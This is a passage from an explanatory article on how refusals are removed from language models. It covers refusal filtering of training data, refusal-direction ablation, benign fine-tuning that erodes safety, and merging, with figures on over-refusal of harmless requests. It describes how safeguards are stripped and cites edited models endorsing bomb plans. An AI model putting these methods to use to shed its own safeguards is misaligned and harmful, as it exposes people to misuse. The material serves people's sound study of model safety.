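Kim and Kim illustrate the result by asking two versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same two questions. When asked how to blow up a house, the version trained on both parts apologised and declined. The version trained only on rationales didn't apologise, but it warned that this was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the first version apologised again and recommended caution with balloons, while the second explained how to inflate one.

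The same thing happened with all four models. The table gives each model's compliance rate, the share of requests it answered, for the harmful requests in AdvBench and for the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but contain dangerous-sounding words.

| Base model | AdvBench: both parts | AdvBench: rationale only | XSTest: both parts | XSTest: rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 2% | 39% | 71% |
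| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1% | 4% | 49% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 3% | 37% | 65% |

Removing the refusal statements made the models much more likely to answer harmless requests and hardly more likely to answer harmful ones. On a second set of harmful requests, the models trained only on rationales complied with 3% to 6%, compared with 0% to 3% for those trained on both rationales and refusal statements, so they may have been slightly less safe. The models did not differ consistently on disguised requests designed to get around their training.

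The result also held when Kim and Kim changed the experiment. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on rationales complied with 1% of AdvBench requests and 75% of the harmless XSTest requests. Using 2,048 refusals instead of 256 made little difference to the smaller Llama model trained on rationales. The change most relevant to filtering was cutting each rationale to its first sentence. That one sentence of disapproval per example was enough to keep the smaller model's compliance with AdvBench at 2%.

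Kim and Kim think the statements cause over-refusal because the same opening repeatedly appears beside words such as "kill" and "shoot", and the model comes to link them. The opening needn't express a refusal or contain anything a phrase filter would look for. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the smaller Llama model's compliance with the harmless XSTest requests fell from 71% to 44%.

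Kim and Kim weren't trying to make uncensored models, but their results suggest that deleting stock phrases from training data doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to refuse. However, they didn't train a version without any of the 256 refusals, so some of the models' reluctance may have come from pretraining or the ordinary examples. The refusals also made up a fifth of the training data. Stray lectures are surely much rarer in a filtered file like Hartford's, so their effect could be weaker.

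What remains also depends on whether the maker deletes whole examples or edits them. In the dataset from which Kim and Kim took their refusals, 1,922 of the 2,163 answers (89%) opened with a recognisable refusal phrase and then explained the refusal. A filter that listed all those phrases would delete the 1,922 answers and leave at most 241 that might still teach a model to refuse. Cutting only the opening phrases would leave all 1,922 explanations in the data.

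## Training a base model on refusal-free data

Once a developer has a dataset with few refusals, they train the base model on it with ordinary instruction tuning. The tuned model usually answers harmful requests without being told how to treat them, though not always. Whether it does depends heavily on what the base model learned before tuning.

### What deletion does to the training

Instruction tuning works by lowering a number called the loss, which is large when the model finds the example answer improbable. For one example, the loss is

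L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | request, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is a token of the answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the earlier part of the answer. The sum includes only answer tokens. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) write the sum with an indicator that is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for all others.

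With natural logarithms, a token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a 100% chance, 0.69 if the chance was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training changes the weights to reduce the total loss over the dataset, which makes the example answers more probable.

In WizardLM's original data, the spy's puzzle adds one term to the loss for every token of ChatGPT's refusal. Training shrinks those terms by making the refusal more likely. A filter that deletes the example removes the terms, but the loss still has no term that penalises a refusal. The maker has therefore only avoided showing the model refusals, and has not trained it to comply with harmful requests.

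The remaining examples indirectly make refusals less likely. At each point in an answer, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Suppose a base model asked for a pancake recipe would begin with "Mix" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. Training on a recipe that begins with "Mix" might raise the 5% to 60%, leaving 40% for all other openings, including "Sorry". The model uses the same weights for every request, so some of this change carries over to requests that were never in the data. How much carries over can't be calculated from the formula and has to be measured in experiments.

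### Why answering generalises

An and colleagues trained models on answers without the requests, a method they call response tuning. Each training example consisted of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an answer to a question the model never saw. If models learned from instruction tuning how to connect an answer to a request, models trained this way should have written fluent answers unrelated to what users asked.

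Training on answers alone, without the requests, produced working assistants. Human raters judged replies to 805 test requests. They rated 5% of the replies from the untuned base model Llama-3.1-8B as excellent, compared with 97% after ordinary instruction tuning on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, and 91% after training on the same answers without the requests. The gap between the two methods was wider with Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people (91% against 79%), and with LIMA, a set of 1,000 selected examples (91% against 82%). When the raters compared the two Alpaca models' replies side by side, they called 80% of the pairs a tie.

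The training text doesn't even have to consist of answers. An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 excerpts from news articles, which GPT-4o had tidied up and rewritten in a friendly tone. The resulting model could explain how bees make honey and how to cook a French omelette. GPT-4 graded its replies at 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.54 to 4.22 for the same model after ordinary instruction tuning.

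The base models may already have been trained on many conversations in the same chat format, so An and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public and contains no such conversations. The main result held.

The most likely explanation is that a base model has read so many questions and answers on the web that it already knows much about what a request asks for and what a suitable reply contains. Tuning mostly teaches it to reply, as an assistant would, and this behavior is not limited to harmless subjects. A model tuned to answer requests for recipes will also tend to write phishing emails on request, provided it read enough of them in pretraining to know what they look like.

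Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Safety Pretraining*, using a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. After instruction tuning in which roughly a tenth of the examples taught it to refuse, the model seldom complied with harmful requests. They then trained it on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems with no harmful content or refusals, and the share of harmful requests it answered nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. Unlike this model, the base models that Hartford used had not been through safety training, but in both cases training on answers without refusals makes a model more inclined to answer.

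### How much refusing is left

What a model learns from answering harmless requests carries over strongly but not completely to harmful ones. Before adding any safety examples, An and colleagues tuned four base models in the ordinary way on 1,000 examples from each dataset and tested them on four collections of harmful requests. The table shows the average share of these requests that each model refused.

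| Base model | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 16% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 22% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20% | 13% | 25% |

Nobody had filtered these datasets for refusals, and GPT-4's answers in Alpaca may well include some. The Dolly results are probably the closest to what refusal-free data would produce, because people wrote the answers and had little reason to decline. The models trained on Dolly complied with 78% to 87% of the harmful requests.

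Some of the remaining refusals may not reflect reluctance. An and colleagues used a larger language model to label the replies, and it counted any reply that made no attempt to supply the information as a refusal. This would include off-topic replies from a model that had misunderstood the request. But the Dolly models refused only 6% to 8% of a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, so confusion probably doesn't explain all of the remaining refusals.

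The same tests help answer a question that Kim and Kim, two of the three researchers, left open in their later work on rationales: whether the explanations made their models likely to refuse or the base models already were. Three of the same base models complied with 65% to 83% of AdvBench requests after tuning on about the same number of Alpaca examples with no safety examples added, but with 4% or less after training on the explanations. The experiments differ in some details, but a gap that large must come mostly from the explanations. Lectures that a phrase filter misses are therefore a real problem for a maker who wants a compliant model, at least when there are many of them.

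Hardly any of the training answers were refusals, so the refusals in the Dolly column probably come from the base model.

### Base models that refuse

Many people assume that a base model has no tendency to refuse. VentureBeat (2025), for example, described base models as having "no built-in guardrails, stylistic preferences, or refusal behaviors". If this is true, a model learns to refuse only during assistant training, and leaving refusals out of the instruction data is enough to prevent it.

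In 2024, interpretability researchers tested three base models, and the chat model built on each, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The pairs were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B and its official chat version, Google's Gemma 2 9B and its official chat version, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

A base model has no chat template, so the researchers had to choose how to present the requests. Qwen's base model worked with the template of its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given the official template, so the researchers changed the template to mark the reply with the word "assistant". For LLaMA, they used Vicuna's format without its system prompt, to avoid steering the model's replies. They always took the model's most probable next token, so the replies were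 not random.

The researchers counted refusals by checking whether a reply began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they also read replies by hand. Like a phrase filter, this count misses unusually worded refusals, which are more common in base models, so the true rate may be higher than 48%. It could also be lower with another prompt, and the researchers warned against taking the exact percentages seriously because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's reply. The safer conclusion is that all three models refused often without the usual assistant training.

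LLaMA 1 7B matters most of the three for the history of uncensored models because it was the base of Hartford's first uncensored WizardLM. It refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna's were long and moralising. Often the reply was that LLaMA did not understand the request or did not know how to carry it out. The researchers called these replies "incompetent refusals", and in von Recum and colleagues' terms they are closer to "cannot" than to "should not".

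Hartford was therefore right that LLaMA was not neutral when he began training it, though "inherent ethical beliefs" overstates a tendency to claim not to know how to do something. Besides not teaching refusals, his dataset of tens of thousands of answers had to displace this habit, which the base model already had when someone addressed it as an assistant. It mostly did, which is further evidence that answering generalises well. When WizardLM-Uncensored does decline a request, the cause may be a refusal that the phrase filter missed or LLaMA's original habit, and the reply alone isn't enough to tell which.

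### The part that the prompt plays

A follow-up check used Pythia 12B, an older and more open base model. With a bare prompt that labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt added at the start, it refused 100%, though many of the refusals were again incompetent.

Vicuna's system prompt introduces a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. It doesn't tell the model to refuse anything, but a base model continues the text as it would a story about such a character. Polite artificial assistants in stories, news articles and product manuals presumably don't explain how to rob people, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction of what comes next. One participant in the discussion of these results suggested that a base model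 would predict less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

The jump from 13% to 100% is still hard to interpret, because there was no matching figure for harmless requests, and a weak model that answers everything with "I'm sorry, I don't understand" would also score 100%. But it suggests that a base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the weights. This matters for uncensored models because instruction tuning uses a template, which often casts the model as an assistant. A maker who borrows Vicuna's prompt format, as Hartford did for one of his later WizardLM models, may also be giving the model a role in which the base model already tends to refuse.

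### Where a base model learns to refuse

Pythia and LLaMA 1 must have learned to refuse mainly from ordinary text. Meta collected the web pages for LLaMA before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the remaining sources, such as books and computer code, are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. But people often decline requests in fiction, on forums and in customer service. The researchers' best guess was that variations of "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how" are very common on the internet. That would explain why older base models more often generate refusals based on inability than on principle.

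After ChatGPT's release, users posted many of their conversations with it online, and some of those pages ended up in the pretraining data of later models. Alibaba trained Qwen 1.5 and Google trained Gemma 2 after that release, and many of the refusals from these base models read much like a chat assistant's. The two models also resembled chat assistants internally. A model's refusal direction is a pattern in its activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. Suppressing this direction almost stopped Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 from refusing but did not work on LLaMA.

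This fits the idea that newer base models learned to refuse from ChatGPT's text, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT, and it differs from the others in many other ways. For example, it was less capable and sometimes just repeated the request. Size can't explain the difference, since the Qwen model has less than a tenth as many parameters, but better training data might, with or without ChatGPT's text.

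Some developers now try to keep AI-generated text out of their pretraining data. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text generated by language models in the pretraining of MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-generated content from the sources it collected. If this works, other companies' assistants should have less influence on the base model than on most other recent ones. Its training data would still include human-written refusals, as LLaMA's did.

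Developers also deliberately make base models more like assistants. For Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, Alibaba mixed instruction data into pretraining to make the model better at following instructions. It also used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. A maker who starts from such a base model gets one already trained on many requests with answers chosen by Alibaba, possibly including refusals. Alibaba disclosed less about Qwen 1.5, but its base model handled a chat template easily, which suggests something similar.

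Google, by contrast, filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output from both the base model and the chat version. Another participant in the discussion proposed that this filtering explained Gemma's refusals, since removing passages in which somebody goes along with a dangerous request might make refusals more likely. The participant later withdrew the idea because LLaMA 1 refused too. Experiments on pretraining give a better reason to doubt it.

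### Safety training moved into pretraining

Maini and colleagues tested whether changing a model's pretraining data can make it safer. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and compared several ways of treating the harmful ones. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by training on the maths problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered after both stages.

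| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus rewritten versions of mildly to moderately harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model comply more. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never read about a danger doesn't learn how to respond to it. On this evidence, filtering alone probably didn't cause Gemma 2's refusals, though Google used a different filter and model, so the effect may have been different.

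The successful changes added text. A language model rewrote harmful pages so that they explained what was wrong. For instance, a page about a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages, scored 4 or 5, became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. Maini and colleagues often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" in these dialogues with personal names or occupations. The moral education texts presented the same material as articles like those on an educational website.

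They also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag. With this method added, the model answered only about 8% of the harmful requests after the maths training.

The effect was visible before any instruction tuning. When Maini and colleagues gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, the ordinary model complied 44% of the time and the model with the full safety treatment 11%. The second model is a base model in the sense that its developers trained it only to predict text, but that text contained refusals they had written for the purpose. Someone who tuned it on refusal-free data would therefore start from a model that already had some training to refuse.

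Neither Maini and colleagues nor the makers of uncensored models seem to have tested whether tuning on refusal-free data would undo the effects of safety pretraining. The maths training offers a hint, since it also used harmless answers without refusals. It did much less damage to the safety-pretrained models, whose compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly. A full instruction dataset like WizardLM's would probably do more damage, because it is larger and covers much more of what users ask.

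The timing of the rewritten texts and refusals also affects how safe the base model is. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens and varied when this material was added. They introduced it at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never, and used only safe text until then. Under ordinary text generation, the base models that received the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe.

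This result agrees with the earlier finding about filtering but is not independent of it, because the two groups of researchers overlap and used the same small model design and the same rewritten data. It is uncertain whether the pattern holds for a model a hundred times larger.

### What large developers filter out

Public reports on larger models describe filtering more often than added refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes removing harmful content, above all hazardous knowledge about biology, from the pretraining data with filters first built for GPT-4o. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of personal data and of sexually explicit and other "not safe for work" content. Its developers plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm in future models.

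Filtering of this sort affects what a model knows more directly than whether it refuses. Deleting refusals from the instruction data can get a model to discuss a subject but can't replace what pretraining left out. A version of Beam tuned to refuse nothing might agree to write the erotic roleplay that Hartford defends but write it badly, because its pretraining data contained hardly any. Someone comparing it with an uncensored model built on LLaMA might take this gap in ability for leftover censorship, which in a way it is, but changing the instruction data would not remove it.

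If OpenAI's filters removed most of the dangerous biology from the training data, a model that had lost every refusal would still give poor guidance on it. That is a partial comfort to people who worry about misuse, but the model card gives no measure of how much dangerous material got through.

### Models with no base version to train

This method requires access to a base model. Hartford had one in LLaMA, but nobody outside OpenAI has access to the base models behind gpt-oss. In August 2025, OpenAI released only the weights of the two finished models, which it had already trained to reason step by step and to refuse some requests. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, an article in Lambert's newsletter on open models, treats the omission as predictable but says it "matters substantially for researchers".

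OpenAI was not unusual in this. When the Chinese company Z.ai released base models alongside its GLM-4.5 chat models in 2025, Interconnects called this "rare these days". Developers have little commercial reason to publish a base model, since most customers want an assistant, and a developer that hopes its safety training will last has a reason to withhold the base model.

Outsiders can try to reconstruct a base model from a released chat model. Within two weeks of the gpt-oss release, the researcher Jack Morris published a version of the smaller model that he had retrained to continue ordinary text. According to VentureBeat, it produces things that the original would refuse to write, and it can reproduce passages from some copyrighted books. Morris said that he had approximated the base model's behaviour "with some error", and had not recovered OpenAI's original weights. Given a prompt that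 labels the speakers as a human and an assistant, his model sometimes still responds like a polite chatbot.

That leftover politeness could be a remnant of OpenAI's assistant training that the retraining missed. But Pythia also acted like an apologetic assistant when the prompt described one, even though it had never been trained as an assistant. Without OpenAI's real base model to test, no one can say how much of the chatbot's behavior was there before the assistant training.

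A maker who wants to follow Hartford's method exactly can still use an older base model. In 2025, Nous Research built the larger Hermes 4 models by tuning Llama 3.1, which Meta had released the year before. The drawback is that the uncensored model inherits the older model's knowledge and abilities. Makers of an uncensored gpt-oss have to start with a model that OpenAI has already trained to refuse.

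## Changing a released chat model instead

A released chat model such as gpt-oss already works as an assistant. Its weights encode the knowledge and manner its developer gave it, along with its refusals. Someone who wants an uncensored version can try to change the refusals and keep the rest.

Altered models can keep the original model's tone. In a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public, Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska counterterrorism research centre NCITE, described the "bubbly persona" of some altered models, which call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. The cheerfulness presumably comes from the developer's training, which favoured encouraging replies to harmless plans. With the refusals removed, the model encourages harmful plans too.

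People alter chat models mainly by fine-tuning them on more examples, merging them with other models, or editing their weights so that the model can no longer use its refusal direction. This last method is called refusal ablation, or "abliteration" among its users.

### The refusal direction

When a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded these numbers for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They averaged each set and took the difference:

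refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose a very small model represented each token with three numbers, which averaged (5, 2, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0, 0), so only the first number separates the two kinds of request. In a real model the difference is spread over thousands of numbers, but it still defines one direction, and researchers can measure how far any activation lies along it.

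Arditi and colleagues then tested whether this direction affects what a model does, using 13 chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they erased the part of the activations that lay along the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

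The yoga reply is important evidence that erasing the pattern doesn't stop refusals simply by damaging the network, because damage wouldn't explain why the model refused fluently when the researchers added the same pattern back in. Refusal ablation makes the erasure permanent by building it into the weights.

Nobody yet knows whether the "refusal direction" represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues point out that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, which is plausible, since they calculated it by comparing dangerous requests with safe ones. The direction can also exist before any assistant training, as the experiments on the base models of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 showed.

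The edit also doesn't remove every refusal. On one standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without a system prompt but only 22.6% of the time with Meta's default one, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Two people who use the same edited model with different system prompts may therefore disagree about how uncensored it is.

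### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues looked only at harmful requests. Models also decline requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined whether a single direction covers those refusals too. It calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most of the values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were near 0. They would be close to 1 if all refusals used the same direction.

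Erasing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear or impossible requests. An edited model may still, for example, ask for text that the user forgot to paste in. In this respect, refusal ablation may do less harm than Hartford's phrase filter, which deleted honest admissions along with moral objections.

The 11 directions also had much in common. Pushing a model far enough along almost any of them made it refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording, with one producing moral objections and another short statements of confusion. When the researchers calculated a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, erasing it suppressed every kind. A model therefore seems to have a shared mechanism for refusing, along with parts specific to the reason for the refusal.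 Arditi and colleagues' single direction approximates safety refusals well and other refusals less well.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on full answers to harmful requests teaches it to answer such requests. Harmless data can have a similar, weaker effect, as it did on the small model that Maini and colleagues trained on maths problems. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this effect of harmless data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets, then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst grade.

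| Chat model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Nobody had chosen these datasets to make a model less safe. But the loss is computed only on the new examples, so training can weaken the model's refusals without increasing the loss.

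*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why refusals weaken so easily. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, it may depend on a small part of the weights, and a model may quickly return towards patterns from pretraining, which used far more data. These explanations are compatible. The first fits instruction data particularly well, because such data trains a model to start answering at once, and a reply that begins with the first step of a plan seldom turns into a refusal.

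How much harmless training data weakens a chat model's refusals depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In their main experiment, which covered seven of the models, training on Alpaca noticeably weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Dolly did so in 18 runs and a set of coding instructions in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had no such effect. Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to rob a bank both before and after training on the maths problems, but after training on Alpaca it began to give a numbered plan.

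The same maths problems did more damage to Maini and colleagues' small model, perhaps because its safety training was much lighter than a commercial chat model's. Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the share of harmful requests answered typically differed by 5 points and once by 26. A hobbyist who tunes one model once and measures a 10-point change therefore can't be sure that the data caused it.

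### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses less might have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate the two kinds of request using only the original chat model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. The change appeared at the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer. The gap between harmful and harmless requests at that point had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they had held. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards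 the harmless side.

So fine-tuning seems to leave the recognition of harm mostly intact but weaken its effect on the answer. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the compliance, since the two could occur together without one causing the other. Recognition held up less well on requests from sources the classifiers hadn't been trained on, where the gap at the end of the request fell to 84% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals.

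Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing causal evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals, and in the worst case the share of unsafe answers rose from near zero to 85.7%. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew sooner and ended up higher. They also copied activations between a model's original and fine-tuned versions and found that the final layers had the most control over whether it refused.

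Guo and colleagues found that training on a few safety examples was enough to make a fine-tuned model refuse again, which suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed its ability to refuse. Even without any such training, starting the model's reply with a fixed, refusal-like phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Perhaps some datasets do more damage because they resemble the data that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from Llama-2 base models. They trained some on safety examples that resembled the data planned for later fine-tuning, and others on examples that didn't.

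Models usually ended up less safe when their safety data was similar to the data later used to fine-tune them. The largest difference was in a 13-billion-parameter model tuned to summarise text-message conversations. It gave unsafe answers to 80.33% of harmful requests when its safety data was similar to the conversations, and to 70.00% when it was dissimilar.

This 10.33-point difference probably overstates the effect, because the two kinds of 13-billion-parameter model already differed by about 6 points on average before the later fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter models give a cleaner comparison. They started almost level, and their gap after training on Alpaca was 5 points. Even the 13-billion-parameter model with dissimilar safety data went from about 10% unsafe answers to 70%, so similarity seems to matter much less than whether the model is fine-tuned at all.

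Guo and colleagues reached a related conclusion by comparing three sets of harmless examples: some that pulled the weights strongly against safety, some that hardly did, and some chosen at random. All three sets did comparable damage. Choosing data carefully can reduce the loss of refusals, but neither experiment suggests that it would usually prevent that loss.

### How much the missing refusals add

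A chat model tuned on refusal-free data loses refusals partly because the data contains none and partly because of the tuning itself. Its maker may attribute the whole loss to removing refusals from the data, although tuning on the unfiltered dataset would have caused some of it.

Qi and colleagues tried to protect GPT-3.5 during fine-tuning by mixing refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca dataset. Their results roughly separate the effect of tuning itself from the effect of leaving out refusals. Tuning on Alpaca alone raised the share of replies given the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusals added, the share rose to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it rose to 22.1%. The refusals therefore prevented about 10 points of the 26-point rise, and using four times as many didn't help. On these figures, tuning itself caused more than half of the loss of safety.

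The proportion depends on the data, though. Hsiung and colleagues tried a similar remedy on their 7-billion-parameter model with the most safety training. When they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, adding refusals to the data cut unsafe answers from 32.33% to 21.67%, much as in the experiment with GPT-3.5. When they fine-tuned it on the message summaries, adding refusals cut unsafe answers from 29.67% to 2.67%, slightly below the model's rate before fine-tuning.

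Both groups added refusals written for safety training, which are seldom in the datasets that people run phrase filters on. The refusals in an ordinary instruction dataset are more scattered, and some reject harmless requests, like ChatGPT's reply to the spy. They would probably protect a model less, so deleting them should weaken its safeguards less than these experiments suggest. Tuning one copy of a chat model on Hartford's filtered WizardLM data and another on the original data would directly measure the effect of deleting them.

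Fine-tuning doesn't usually remove all the effects of a chat model's safety training. Hsiung and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it gave unsafe answers to 55.33% of harmful requests, compared with 32.33% for the model with the most safety training. A chat model tuned on refusal-free data is therefore likely to refuse more than a base model tuned on the same data.

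### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging, without further training. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, a simple average gives the merged model 0.4. The models normally need to have the same architecture and be derived from the same earlier model, or weights in the same position won't have the same function. People merge models in the hope of combining their abilities. For example, a hobbyist might merge a model that writes good stories with one that seldom refuses.

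A merged model doesn't necessarily refuse in proportion to how much of each parent it contains. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, and notes that researchers have hardly studied how well merged models resist disguised harmful requests. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a merge of two preference-trained models often scores better on overall preference tests than either parent. It recommends testing safety again after each merge, because a merged model may behave safely at some levels of ability and not at others.

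Merging also makes it hard to say what an uncensored model should be compared with. A merged model has at least two parents, which may themselves be merges. If it refuses less often than one of its parents, the cause could be the other parent's lack of refusals, the other parent's different training data, or the averaging.

### Side effects

Removing refusals from a model can change its other behaviour too. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* compared refusal ablation with one kind of fine-tuning on six models. The table gives the results for two of the models. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The last column gives the share of summaries that contradicted the text they summarised.

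| Model | Harmful requests refused | IFEval score | Inaccurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 99.4% | 86.8 | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 24.6% | 54.7 | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal-ablated | 38.7% | 86.3 | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 98.4% | 79.9 | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 24.9% | 30.9 | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal-ablated | 9.9% | 80.3 | 43.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's refusals more than ablation did, but it lowered the model's IFEval score by 32 points, while ablation lowered it by half a point. For Llama-3.1-8B, ablation was better on every measure in the table if the aim is a compliant and capable model. Across all six models and seven general tests, scores fell by an average of 13.4% after fine-tuning and 2.2% after ablation.

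Fine-tuning may not always do this much damage. The training data included a small share of harmful examples, so it wasn't like Hartford's refusal-free data, and good instruction data would presumably have preserved instruction following better. Qi and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned models still performed well on harmless tasks. Ablation didn't always work well either. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers still refused 70.6% of harmful requests after the edit, down from 81.2%, and its general scores fell by about 5%.

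The same study found that harmless fine-tuning can bring refusals back. All six ablated models refused more after training on OpenHermes, an instruction dataset, than they had just after the edit. This seems to contradict the evidence that harmless fine-tuning reduces refusals, especially as OpenHermes had been cleaned to remove them. A possible explanation is that ablation blocks one path from recognising harm to declining, and further training lets the model use what remains of the others. If so, the effect of a refusal-free dataset depends on the state of the model before training.

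Other knowledge tests also show that ablation does little general damage. This matters to researchers who use refusal-ablated models as experimental controls, since they need to know whether the edit has harmed anything else. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ablation changed five models' scores by less than a point and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 2.1 points. Removing a random direction instead changed scores by at most 0.6 points.

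TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, is an exception. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues edited, the score fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They suggest this is because the test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model edited to stop refusing may also be less likely to challenge a false premise.

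Exams measure what a model can do and may miss changes in what it tends to do. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes in a task that doesn't prompt refusals. Two models and their refusal-ablated versions read the same briefings on 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming week. The four models made 21,600 predictions in all, and the unedited models never refused.

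Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty when explaining the weaknesses of their predictions. However, Gemma's average stated confidence fell by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. A user therefore can't learn one correction for the edit's effect on "personality" and apply it to every model.

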